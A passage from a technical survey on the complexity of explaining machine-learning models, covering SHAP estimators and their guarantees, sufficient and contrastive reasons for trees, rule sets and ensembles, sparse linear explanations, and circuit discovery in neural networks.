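A regression on n features has to store and solve a system with n² entries. Adalina, the estimator by Li and colleagues, needs only a few vectors of length n. It subtracts the average of v, which it estimates from the same coalitions as the scores. To do this, it keeps three running averages, which it updates after each evaluation and combines at the end. They track the scores without any surrogate, the average of v, and the correction that subtracting a constant would require.

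If v lies between −C and C, Adalina needs

(36 · n · D · C²/ε²) · ln(4/δ)

evaluations to keep the length of the error vector below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for ε up to 2C. For Shapley values, D is a constant below 10. Earlier analyses of comparable methods had an extra factor of log n or grew with 1/δ instead of its logarithm. Li and colleagues remove the log n by bounding the error vector as a whole instead of adding up failure probabilities feature by feature.

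With 100 features, outputs between 0 and 1 (so that C = 1/2 after a shift), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 3.2 million evaluations. If we subtract a fixed 1/2 instead of the estimated average, the same paper's bound requires only 300,000. Adalina's bound is larger because its proof accounts for the error in estimating the average. However, this error soon becomes negligible, and the adaptive version has the lower mean squared error whenever the average of v is not close to 1/2.

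Whether storing n² numbers is a problem depends on what the players are. If they are the 3,072 input values of an image, n² is 9.4 million numbers, or about 75 megabytes, which fits in any laptop's memory. For a million training examples, n² is a trillion numbers, or 8 terabytes.

### The guarantees side by side

| Estimator | Error that is bounded | Assumptions | Evaluations of v | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
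| Permutation sampling | every score, by ε | outputs between 0 and 1 | (n + 1) · (2/ε²) · ln(2n/δ) | order n |
| Leverage SHAP | regression error, by 1 + ε times the minimum | none on v | O(n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)) | order n² or more |
| Regression-adjusted, k parts | squared length, by ε times the surrogate's weighted squared error | independent draws, k ≥ 2 | k²n/(εδ) | depends on surrogate |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, original or leverage sampling | length, by ε | v between −C and C | O((n log n/ε²) · log(1/δ)) | order n |
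| Unbiased KernelSHAP with geometric-mean sampling, and Adalina | length, by ε | v between −C and C | O((n/ε²) · log(1/δ)) | order n |
| First-order analysis by Liu and colleagues | mean squared error, approximately | independent draws | n times a power of log n | depends on surrogate |

ε means different things in different rows. To keep the error vector's length below η, Leverage SHAP needs ε = η²/(n · R), so its second term becomes n · (n · R)/(η²δ). For outputs between 0 and 1, n · R is at most 2 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is about 10 for 100 features and grows like log n. Adalina's bound is therefore better by a factor of log n in the worst case and depends far less on δ. But Leverage SHAP's bound, unlike Adalina's, improves when v is close to additive.

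The assumption on v also affects which sampling distribution is best. Chen and colleagues constructed a value function for which geometric-mean sampling is worse than leverage sampling by a factor of √n. Li and colleagues point out that their own bound does not cover this function, because its values grow in proportion to n.

### Experiments

Musco and Witter trained boosted trees (100 trees of depth 4) on eight datasets and computed exact scores with TreeSHAP so that they could measure each estimator's error. The table gives mean errors over 100 runs with ten evaluations per feature. Each error is the squared distance between the estimated and exact score vectors, divided by the squared length of the exact score vector.

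| Dataset | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP, unpaired | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (8 features) | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | 0.0124 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetes (10) | 0.0592 | 0.0079 | 0.0328 | 0.0023 |
| Adult (12) | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0425 | 0.0042 |
| Correlated | 0.0471 | 0.0117 | 0.0308 | 0.0066 |
| Independent | 0.0269 | 0.0051 | 0.0161 | 0.0026 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0332 | 0.0051 |
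| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0672 | 0.0139 |

On the eighth dataset, IRIS, the budget covers all 16 coalitions of its four features. Because the errors are squared, 0.0139 means the error vector is about 12 per cent as long as the score vector. Leverage sampling by itself removes between 29 and 59 per cent of plain KernelSHAP's squared error. Pairing has a larger effect, reducing Leverage SHAP's error by a further factor of at least 4.7. The library's KernelSHAP already uses pairing. Over budgets from 5 to 160 evaluations per feature, Leverage SHAP's squared error is on average half that of the library's KernelSHAP, roughly the same reduction as doubling the number of evaluations would give.

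The released code fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. A version with random counts, closer to the one in the proof, has similar errors.

Witter and colleagues also used eight datasets, four of them the same, with 40 evaluations per feature. For datasets with fewer than 30 features, they explained a neural network and found the exact scores by evaluating every coalition. For the rest, they explained a random forest and found the exact scores with a fast algorithm for trees.

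| Estimator | Mean relative squared error, all eight datasets | Adult only |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 0.00426 |
| KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | 0.00088 | 0.00157 |
| Additive surrogate, k = 10 | 0.00054 | 0.00083 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 0.00054 |
| Tree MSR, k = 10 | 0.00014 | 0.00002 |

A tree surrogate has an advantage when the model it imitates is a forest, and on NHANES its error is 279 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's. Its error is still 31 times smaller on Adult, which is small enough for the comparison to use a neural network. With few evaluations, the trees fit badly and Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP. Training one tree surrogate on all the data, instead of splitting the sample, is 2.6 to 9.9 times faster but typically gives 1.8 times the error.

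Li and colleagues tested Adalina on boosted trees for twelve datasets with 32 to 3,072 features, using 1,000 evaluations per feature on most datasets and 20 on the largest. They again computed the exact scores from the trees, and they compared Adalina only with other methods that use linear memory. For Shapley values, unbiased KernelSHAP with a surrogate proportional to coalition size was sometimes much better than Adalina, but Adalina did consistently well for other weightings of the marginal contributions. The Shapley result fits the running example, where subtracting an average for each size leaves about half as much error as subtracting a single average.

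In these three sets of experiments, all the exact scores for models with many features come from trees. The results therefore do not show how accurate the estimators are on neural networks with many features.

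## Explanations limited to a few features

A SHAP explanation of a model with 100 features contains 100 numbers, one for each feature. A rejected loan applicant may only want to know which few facts settled the decision, or which few changes would reverse it. Finding these shorter explanations is a separate computational problem, and it can be hard even for a model whose SHAP scores are easy to compute.

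### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason for an input x is a set S of features such that every input that agrees with x on S gets the same class as x. A contrastive reason for x is a set S of features such that changing only features in S can change the class.

In the running example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) with input (1, 1, 1), the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} are sufficient reasons, because fixing either pair guarantees acceptance. The sets {1} and {2, 3} are contrastive reasons. Every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive reason, since otherwise the class could change while the sufficient features stayed fixed. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive reason is sufficient.

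A single rare exception stops a set from being sufficient, so sufficient reasons are often too large to be useful. A δ-sufficient reason only has to preserve the class with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random. For an accepted input, this probability is the coalition value v(S) from conditional SHAP. If the features are independent fair coin flips, v({1}) = 3/4, so {1} is a 3/4-sufficient reason for (1, 1, 1).

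A reason is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a reason, and smallest if no other reason has fewer features. For example, if the model rejects the input (0, 0, 0) and both {1} and {2, 3} are minimal reasons for the rejection, only {1} is smallest.

### Dropping features one at a time

An algorithm can find a minimal sufficient reason for a decision tree by starting with all the features and dropping, one at a time, any feature whose removal leaves the set sufficient. It tests whether a set is sufficient by deleting every branch that contradicts the set's fixed values and checking whether the remaining leaves all have the same class. On (0, 0, 0), dropping feature 1 first leads to {2, 3}, while dropping feature 3 and then feature 2 leads to {1}. Ordyniak and colleagues use this procedure to show that a minimal sufficient reason for a tree can be found in polynomial time.

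For a decision set, even checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason is hard. A decision set is a collection of if-then rules that all lead to one class, with the other class as the default, so it is equivalent to a DNF formula. The empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the model gives every input the same class. Deciding whether a DNF formula does this is coNP-complete, even with three features per rule.

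Dropping features one at a time can also fail for δ-sufficient reasons, because fixing more features can lower the probability that the model keeps its prediction. Suppose a model with three binary features rejects an input only when exactly one feature is 0, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The model accepts with probability 5/8 when no features are fixed, 1/2 when one or two are fixed, and 1 when all three are fixed. For δ = 0.6, the procedure starts with all three features, cannot drop any of them, and stops, although the empty set is already a δ-sufficient reason. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding a minimal δ-sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026).

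### Smallest reasons for a decision tree

The smallest contrastive reason for a decision tree is easy to find. Each leaf of the opposite class gives a list of the features whose tests x fails on the way to that leaf. Changing those features sends x to the leaf, so the shortest list is the smallest contrastive reason. In a tree for the running example that splits on x1, x2 and x3 in turn, the lists for (1, 1, 1) are {1} and {2, 3}.

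A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains a feature from each of these same lists, because fixing that feature at its value in x makes the corresponding leaf unreachable. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is an instance of hitting set, a standard NP-hard problem where the goal is to choose the fewest elements that include at least one from every set in a given family.

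The reduction also works in the other direction, which proves hardness. Given any family of sets, the construction uses one binary feature per element and a tree that accepts an input exactly when the features with value 1 form one of the sets. The input to be explained is all zeros. If S contains no element of some set, the features in that set can all switch to 1 while S stays at 0, and the tree accepts. If S contains an element of every set, the tree rejects every input in which S stays at 0. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the hitting sets. For the family {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d}, no single element hits all three sets, but b and c together do, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features.

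The tree has one accepting leaf per set, so it takes polynomial time to build. Hitting set is also W[2]-hard in the solution size k, and the reduction preserves k. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a tree is therefore unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the reason. The problem is in XP, however, because an algorithm can try all sets of at most k features.

Trees still allow a good approximation. The standard greedy method for hitting set repeatedly picks the feature that appears in the most lists that contain none of the features already picked. Its solution is at most 1 + ln m times as large as the smallest one, where m is the number of lists. With 1,000 leaves of the opposite class, this factor is about 7.9.

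### Rules and ensembles

Contrastive reasons are harder to find for decision sets than for decision trees. If each rule requires all the features in some set to be 1, and the explained input is all ones, then changing the class means setting at least one feature in every rule to 0, which is the hitting set problem again. Ordyniak and colleagues show with a branching algorithm that the problem is tractable when both the rules and the reason are small. The algorithm also works for decision lists, in which the first rule that applies determines the class.

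For each rule of the opposite class, the algorithm looks for the smallest change that makes that rule the first to apply. It starts by changing the features that violate this target rule. If an earlier rule still applies, some feature in that rule must also change, so the algorithm tries changing each one that it has not already changed and that does not appear in the target rule.

The running example, as a decision list, has two accepting rules, "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" and "x1 = 1 and x3 = 1", followed by a default of rejection. For the input (1, 1, 1), the target is the default. The first rule applies, so the algorithm branches on features 1 and 2. Changing feature 1 disables both rules and gives the contrastive reason {1}. Changing feature 2 leaves the second rule active, so the algorithm branches again and finds {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The smallest of the three sets is {1}.

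If each rule has at most a features and at most k changes are allowed, the search needs about a^k branches for each target rule. For a = 3 and k = 5, that is 243 branches, whereas trying every set of five features in a model with 1,000 features would mean checking about 8 · 10^12 sets.

Ordyniak and colleagues first classified these problems in 2024, then extended and strengthened the classification in 2025. The table gives their main results for explanations of a single input. As in coNP, the prefix co- means that "yes" and "no" answers swap roles.

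| Model | Parameter | Reason sought | Sufficient | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | none | minimal | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | none | smallest | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Decision tree | size of the reason | smallest | W[2]-hard, in XP | polynomial |
| Decision set or list | features per rule | minimal | para-coNP-hard | para-NP-hard |
| Decision set or list | size of the reason | smallest | para-coNP-hard | W[2]-hard, in XP |
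| Decision set or list | size of the reason and features per rule | smallest | para-coNP-hard | FPT |
| Decision set or list | number of rules | smallest | FPT | FPT |
| Voting trees | size of the largest tree | minimal | para-coNP-hard | para-NP-hard |
| Voting trees | number of trees | minimal | coW[1]-hard, in XP | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| Voting trees | number of trees | smallest | para-NP-hard | W[1]-hard, in XP |
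| Voting trees | number and size of trees | smallest | FPT | FPT |
| Voting decision sets or lists | number of models and rules per model | smallest | FPT | FPT |

Much as with SHAP scores, having few trees makes voting trees easier to explain, but having small trees does not. The FPT results for ensembles come from a general theorem about Boolean circuits with a bounded number of majority gates. The theorem expresses "S is a sufficient reason" as a fixed logical formula and solves it in FPT time parameterized by the circuit's rank-width, a measure of how complicated its connections are. In each tree, only the rarer kind of leaf counts towards the parameter, so a tree with a thousand rejecting leaves and four accepting ones counts as four. But the bound on rank-width grows exponentially, and for five trees with four such leaves each it is already 3 · 2^20, or about three million. The theorem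 therefore shows that the problem is FPT but does not give a practical algorithm.

Ordyniak and colleagues also study rules that are not tied to a particular input, such as "x1 = 0 guarantees rejection". For a decision tree, finding the shortest such rule is W[1]-hard in its length k, but it is not known whether the problem is NP-hard. The tree in their proof grows with 2^k, which is acceptable for an FPT reduction but too large for a polynomial-time one.

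### Five perceptrons

A smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a single linear classifier (perceptron). Suppose the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the cutoff is 6, and the input is all ones. The weighted sum is 10, so the decision stays the same as long as the sum drops by at most 4. Fixing the features with the largest weights minimizes how far the others can lower the sum. If only the first feature is fixed, the others can lower it by 6, which is too much. If the first two are fixed, the others can lower it by only 3, so {1, 2} is a smallest sufficient reason.

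Combining a few linear classifiers by vote makes the problem much harder. Bassan and colleagues prove that with two classifiers, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete, and finding a smallest contrastive reason is NP-complete. With five, finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains the problems an NP algorithm could solve with an oracle for coNP problems. The problem fits this class because it asks whether there is a small set of features such that every way of filling in the others preserves the predicted class.

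Their proof reduces from a version of subset sum with the same "there is … such that for all …" structure. As with SHAP scores for linear classifiers, the proof needs weights with many digits.

A problem's level in the hierarchy affects which software can help solve it. SAT solvers decide whether some input makes a Boolean formula true, and people use them for NP problems because they are often fast in practice. A Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem can require exponentially many calls to such a solver in the worst case. For a fixed number of voting trees, Bassan and colleagues give a better method, which lists all minimal contrastive reasons in polynomial time and then solves a single NP problem to find a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each reason.

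### Approximating the smallest reason

Accepting a small probability of error makes approximation much harder. For circuits, even checking whether a set is δ-sufficient requires comparing a count of accepted inputs with a threshold. Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that it is NP-hard to distinguish the following two cases for a circuit with n features and any fixed ε > 0:

- some set of at most n^ε features is a (1 − ε)-sufficient reason;
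- no set of fewer than n − n^ε features is even an ε-sufficient reason.

*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these cases for decision trees either, unless SAT has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, one whose running time has an exponent that may grow like a power of log n. With n = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, the first case has ten features that preserve the class with probability 75 per cent, while in the second no set of 9,989 features preserves it with a probability of even 25 per cent. The theorem concerns the limit of large n, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the gap.

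Much of the gap comes from padding. Take a tree T on n features for which it is hard to tell whether some choice of features to fix to 1 makes T output 1 almost always, or whether T hardly ever outputs 1 under any such choice. Add m new features, where m is much larger than n, and let the new model output T OR (all m new features are 1). The input to be explained is all ones. If a good choice exists for T, fixing at most n features makes the new model output 1 almost always. Otherwise, the only way to get a 1 with reasonable probability is to fix nearly all the new features.

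For circuits, the hard T comes from replacing each variable of a formula with a long AND of fresh features. Fixing all the features in an AND to 1 makes that variable 1, and leaving them random makes it almost certainly 0. A set of fixed features can therefore represent any assignment to the formula. This does not work for trees, because finding an input that a tree accepts is easy. Kozachinskiy instead constructs a tree with a small gap in acceptance probability and amplifies the gap by combining many independent copies. The resulting tree has quasi-polynomial size, which is why the theorem needs the stronger assumption.

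Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) summarise the earlier results as ruling out any approximation factor of d^(1−α), for d features and any α > 0, for both neural networks and trees. Returning all the features already achieves a factor of d whenever the smallest reason is non-empty, so little improvement on that is possible in the worst case. These results are consistent with the logarithmic factor for trees at δ = 1, because at that threshold each opposite leaf imposes a separate requirement, whereas for smaller δ the leaves' probabilities trade off against one another.

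### Reasons for a whole dataset

A global explanation uses one set of features to explain the model's behaviour on average. *Unifying Formal Explanations* defines a global δ-sufficient reason as a set S such that fixing the features in S preserves the class with probability at least δ, averaged over inputs x from the distribution. A global δ-contrastive reason is a set S such that randomising S while keeping the other features fixed changes the class with average probability at least δ.

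Dropping features one at a time can fail to find a minimal local reason, but it always ends at a minimal global reason, because averaging over inputs ensures that fixing another feature never lowers the probability of agreement. If p is the probability of acceptance given the features in S, then two inputs that agree on S get the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature replaces p with values that average to p, and because this function is convex, its average cannot fall. Bassan and colleagues show that when the distribution is a dataset, the procedure takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

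To approximate the smallest global reason, it matters how a feature's gain depends on the features already present. When features are independent, the global sufficient value is supermodular, which means that a feature's gain never shrinks as the set grows. The running example with fair coins has these values:

| Fixed features | Average probability of the same class |
|---|---|
| none | 17/32 |
| {1} | 26/32 |
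| {2} or {3} | 18/32 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 28/32 |
| {2, 3} | 20/32 |
| all | 1 |

Feature 3 raises the sufficient value by 1/32 when it is added first, by 2/32 when it is added to either {1} or {2}, and by 4/32 when it is added last. The contrastive value of S is 1 minus the sufficient value of the remaining features, so these gains occur in reverse order, with 4/32 when feature 3 is added first and 1/32 when it is added last. A function like this, whose gains never increase as the set grows, is submodular.

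Submodularity bounds the number of features the greedy method selects. Suppose k features are enough to reach δ and the current set falls short by g. Adding all k would close the gap, and their separate gains sum to at least g, so the best of them gains at least g/k. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and the number of steps is at most k times a logarithm. For global contrastive reasons over a dataset D, Bassan and colleagues obtain a factor of order ln |D|.

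The guarantee is weaker for global sufficient reasons because features may be useful only in combination. For example, if the model computes parity, no proper subset of the features raises the probability above 1/2, so the greedy method has no basis for choosing one feature over another. The factor therefore includes an extra term for curvature, which measures how much a feature's gain can change depending on whether it is added first or last.

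Both guarantees assume independent features, which is a severe restriction for a dataset. If n features each take at least two values and are exactly independent in D, then D must contain every combination of values and so have at least 2^n rows. This makes ln |D| at least 0.69 · n, which is hardly better than returning every feature. A finer form of the contrastive bound depends on the ratio of the full set's value to the weakest single feature's value. In the running example this ratio is (15/32)/(4/32) = 3.75, and its logarithm is 1.3, so the finer bound can be useful when every feature has a noticeable effect.

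For a single input, Bassan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a bounded approximation factor for neural networks or tree ensembles unless P = NP, even when D has only one row. In the case of contrastive reasons, each choice of S gives one mixed input when there is one reference input, and a network can evaluate any Boolean formula on these choices. An algorithm with any approximation factor would have to find a contrastive reason whenever one exists, so it would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

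### Sparse linear explanations

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran explain a prediction with a linear function w that has at most k non-zero weights. Unlike a set of features, which shows only which facts mattered, the weights also show how much and in which direction. The limit k reflects psychological evidence that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables. Features take the values −1 and +1, and w must be anchored, meaning that w·x equals the model's output f(x).

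In one example, a model assigns an applicant an interest rate of 8 per cent. The explanation uses two features: a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30 per cent, which the applicant has, and a credit history of at least ten years, which the applicant lacks. The features have weights of −0.03 and −0.11, so the low debt ratio subtracts 3 percentage points and the short history adds 11.

The quality measure of interest is the relevance error, the average of (f(z) − f(x))²/4 over random inputs z with w·z = w·x. For a classifier with outputs −1 and +1, this is the probability that an input with the same explanation value gets a different class. Minimising it for neural networks is hard for NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP algorithm can solve with an oracle for comparing counts with thresholds. The fidelity error is the average of (w·z − f(z))²/4 over random inputs z without this condition,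 so it is easy to estimate by sampling.

Koriche and colleagues link the two by drawing z near x. Each feature of z independently differs from x with probability e^(−σ)/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a larger σ keeps z closer. Whenever w·z = w·x, anchoring makes w·z equal to f(x), and the two squared errors coincide. The relevance error is therefore at most the fidelity error divided by the probability of this condition. The condition holds at least whenever z agrees with x on the k features that w uses, which has probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. Hence

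relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error

For any fixed σ, the factor grows exponentially in k, but how fast depends on σ:

| σ | Features changed, out of 100 on average | Factor for k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 32 | 1,024 | about a million |
| 1 | 27 | 4.8 | 23 | 526 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

With σ = 0 and k = 10, a fidelity error of 0.01 gives an error bound of about 10, but the error being bounded cannot exceed 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only for short explanations of the model's behaviour close to x. It also compares w with how well a sparse linear function can fit the model, rather than with the lowest possible relevance error.

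Finding the best w for a sample is still NP-hard, but integer programming solves it exactly on problems of moderate size. The number of samples this requires is polynomial in k, the inverse of the permitted error and the logarithm of the number of features, and does not depend on σ. Iterative hard thresholding runs in polynomial time by repeatedly improving w and projecting it back onto the anchored functions with at most k weights. Its guarantee has an additional factor, and its sample size grows like e^(2σ). In experiments on classification and regression, both methods had lower relevance errors than LIME, a popular tool that fits local linear models without anchoring them, and they rarely differed by more than a few hundredths.

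### When exact SHAP scores point elsewhere

Xuanxiang Huang and João Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that exact SHAP scores can mislead people about which features matter. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and they found classifiers in which SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, a problem that better estimators cannot fix because the scores are already exact.

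A model with five binary features shows the effect. It accepts an input if features 2 to 5 are all 1, or if feature 1 is 1 and at least two of the others are 0. When the explained input is all ones, the only minimal sufficient reason is {2, 3, 4, 5}. Feature 1 cannot replace any of these, because the model rejects every input in which exactly one of them is 0.

With fair coins, feature 1 makes a difference only when at least two of the other four are 0. The probability of this is 11/16, 1/2, 1/4, 0 and 0 when 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of them are already fixed. In each case, fixing feature 1 to 1 raises the probability of acceptance by half that amount, so

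φ_1 = 1/5 · 1/2 · (11/16 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 23/160

The average output is 13/32, so the scores sum to 19/32, or 95/160. By symmetry, each of the other features gets 18/160. SHAP therefore ranks feature 1 first, although it is the only feature one can change alone without changing the decision.

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the score reflects something different, namely how learning a feature's value changes the probability of acceptance. If we know nothing else about the input, learning that feature 1 is 1 raises this probability from 13/32 to 3/4, while learning that feature 2 is 1 slightly lowers it, to 12/32. The set {1} is also the smallest 3/4-sufficient reason, so feature 1 becomes relevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense once the threshold drops from 1 to 3/4. Both sides are right about what their measure captures, but a reader could mistake a SHAP ranking for a guide to what would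 preserve or reverse the decision.

Another reply is to keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. Olivier Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva have proposed several alternatives. One sets a coalition's value to the probability that the class stays the same. This helps when class labels are arbitrary numbers, but for an accepted input of a classifier with outputs 0 and 1 it equals the original value, so the scores in the example do not change. Another sets a coalition's value to 1 if the coalition is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature then never changes a coalition's value, so the feature scores 0. In the example, feature 1 scores 0 and the others score 1/4 each.

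Ordinary SHAP scores for a single decision tree can be computed in polynomial time when features are independent, but the corrected scores are #P-hard to compute. In the hitting-set construction, a coalition has value 1 exactly when it contains at least one feature from every set in the family. If each set contains one feature from each of two groups, the value function is an AND of two-variable ORs. Its Shapley values equal those of the corresponding OR of two-variable ANDs, which Kara, Olteanu and Suciu proved #P-hard to compute.

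Permutation sampling still works for trees because testing whether a coalition is sufficient is fast. Bassan and colleagues show that this test is coNP-complete for neural networks and for voting ensembles of as few as two linear classifiers, so even the value of one coalition may be infeasible to compute.

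## Finding circuits inside a network

The previous section covered which input features are enough to fix a decision and which could change it. Researchers ask the same questions about the neurons inside a network. A circuit here is a subset of a network's neurons, together with the connections among them, that reproduces or controls some behaviour. (The Boolean circuits of earlier sections were whole classifiers built from gates.) The search for circuits rests on the hypothesis that a large model uses only a small part of its network for a given task.

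Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard this search is in multilayer perceptrons. Each neuron adds up the weighted outputs of the previous layer and a constant called its bias. It outputs the total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The final neuron instead outputs 1 if its total is positive and 0 otherwise. Removing a neuron means the next layer receives 0 from it.

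### What one can ask for

A network with two hidden neurons can compute the running example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3). Neuron a fires when x1 and x2 are both 1, neuron b fires when x1 and x3 are both 1, and the output is 1 if either fires. The table counts only hidden neurons.

| Query | What to find | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | neurons that give the network's output by themselves | on (1, 1, 1): a alone, or b alone |
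| Necessary circuit | a set that shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit | on (1, 1, 1): a and b together |
| Ablation | neurons whose removal changes the output | on (1, 1, 1): a and b together |
| Clamping | neurons that change the output when held at a chosen value | on (0, 1, 1), with value 1: a, or b |
| Patching | neurons that produce the output for another input y when they take their values from y | on (0, 1, 1), with y = (1, 1, 0): a |
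| Robustness | whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen region | on (1, 1, 1): yes for k = 1, no for k = 2 |

Most of these queries come with a limit on the number of neurons, since the whole network is always a sufficient circuit.

Each query also has a local version, for one input or a short list of inputs, and a global version, for all possible inputs. Neuron a alone gives the right output on seven of the eight inputs, so a test on a few inputs could easily miss its failure on (1, 0, 1).

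### Cliques as circuits

Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons is NP-complete even for a single input. The proof reduces from clique. Given a graph and a number k, it builds a network with four layers in which every connection has weight 1:

- One input neuron receives the value 1.
- Each vertex of the graph has a neuron that passes this 1 on.
- Each edge has a neuron that reads its two endpoints and has bias −1, so it outputs 1 only if both endpoint neurons are present.
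- The output neuron reads all the edge neurons. Its bias is 1 − k(k − 1)/2, so it outputs 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 of them fire.

The whole network outputs 1 if the graph has at least k(k − 1)/2 edges, and a graph with fewer edges has no clique of k vertices. A circuit may have at most u = k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. A sufficient circuit needs the input neuron, the output neuron and at least k(k − 1)/2 working edge neurons, so it can have at most k vertex neurons. But k vertices have that many edges among them only if every pair is joined, so the circuit's vertices form a clique. Conversely, any clique of k vertices gives a sufficient circuit with u neurons.

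For example, let k = 3 and take two graphs with four vertices and four edges, one a triangle with an extra vertex attached and the other a square. Each graph's network has ten neurons, and the circuit may use at most eight. In the first network, the triangle's three vertex neurons and three edge neurons, together with the input and output, form a sufficient circuit of eight neurons. In the square, any three edges touch all four vertices, so the smallest sufficient circuit has nine neurons.

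The constructed network always has four layers, one input, one output and weights of 1, and its largest bias and the size of the circuit depend only on k. Finding a sufficient circuit is therefore W[1]-hard even if all these quantities are parameters at once. The problem is still in XP when the parameter is the circuit's size, because an algorithm can try every small subset, as it can for smallest sufficient reasons for decision trees.

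Each clique of k vertices corresponds to exactly one circuit of the permitted size, so counting sufficient circuits is #P-complete. In general, then, no efficient method can determine whether such circuits are common enough for a heuristic to find one.

The global version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the level above NP. The hardness proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether a DNF formula that is true on every input has k terms that together cover every input. The constructed network has a pair of neurons for each term, and a circuit is faithful on all inputs exactly when the terms it keeps cover every input.

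### Parameters and approximations

Adolfi and colleagues also consider five kinds of approximation. Two allow an algorithm to return a set that is too large, either by at most a fixed number of neurons or by at most any chosen percentage. The other three allow it to give wrong answers for a small number of networks, to give a wrong answer with small probability, or to run for too long with small probability. The table shows that for most queries none of the five helps, assuming the usual conjectures.

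| Query | One input | All inputs | Still hard when all of these are small | Approximations excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases; the circuit's depth, width and size | all five |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, size of the set | all five |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, size of the set | all five |
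| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard | depth, outputs, weights, biases, size of the set | all five |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard | depth, outputs, weights, biases, size of the set | all five |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, k | fixed number |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open | open | |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | polynomial | open | | |
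| Quasi-minimal patching | polynomial | open | | |
| Neurons that respond to a concept | polynomial | open | | |

These problems are fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of neurons, but only because an algorithm can try every subset of neurons. A network of 100 neurons has about 10^30 subsets. Bounding depth and width together has the same effect, since this bounds the total. Neither the algorithms nor the hardness proofs for sufficient circuits establish whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in width alone.

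For robustness, the size of the region under investigation is a more useful parameter. About a million runs are enough to check a region of 20 neurons on one input, however large the rest of the network is. Checking the region on all inputs also requires that the network have few input neurons.

The proof that ablation is hard to approximate uses dominating sets. A dominating set is a set of vertices in a graph such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it. The proof builds a network with one input neuron for each vertex, whose output changes only when, for every vertex, its own neuron or a neighbour's has been removed. The smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output is therefore the same size as the smallest dominating set, so any approximation algorithm for ablation would work equally well for dominating sets. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can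 approximate the smallest dominating set within a constant factor.

Allowing ten extra neurons doesn't help either. In eleven copies of the graph placed side by side, any set that is at most ten neurons too large has no excess in at least one copy. That copy gives an exact answer for the original graph.

For sufficient circuits, the proof rules out an efficient algorithm that can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum, but not one that gets within a fixed factor, such as two. The theorem about wrong answers rules out only heuristics that fail on few networks. It does not rule out a heuristic that fails on one network in a thousand, because that is still a huge number of networks.

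### Why removing neurons one at a time can fail

Like a minimal sufficient reason, a minimal sufficient circuit contains no smaller sufficient circuit. For one input and a network of n neurons, one can remove neurons one at a time until removing any other neuron would change the output. This takes at most about n²/2 runs of the network, but the resulting circuit may not be minimal.

Consider a network of seven neurons: an input, five hidden neurons and an output. On the input of interest, neurons p, q and r all output 1. The next layer computes

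s = max(0, 2p + 2q − 2) and t = max(0, 3r − p − q)

and the output is 1 if s + t is more than 2. With everything in place, s = 2 and t = 1, so the output is 1. Removing any one of the five hidden neurons lowers the sum to 2 or less and changes the output to 0. But if p and q go together, t rises to 3 and the output is 1 again. Neuron s is then superfluous too, so the input, r, t and the output are enough.

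This also shows that a component can be unnecessary for a behaviour even if ablating it changes the network's output. Removing p changes the output, but p is not necessary because the smaller circuit does not contain it.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

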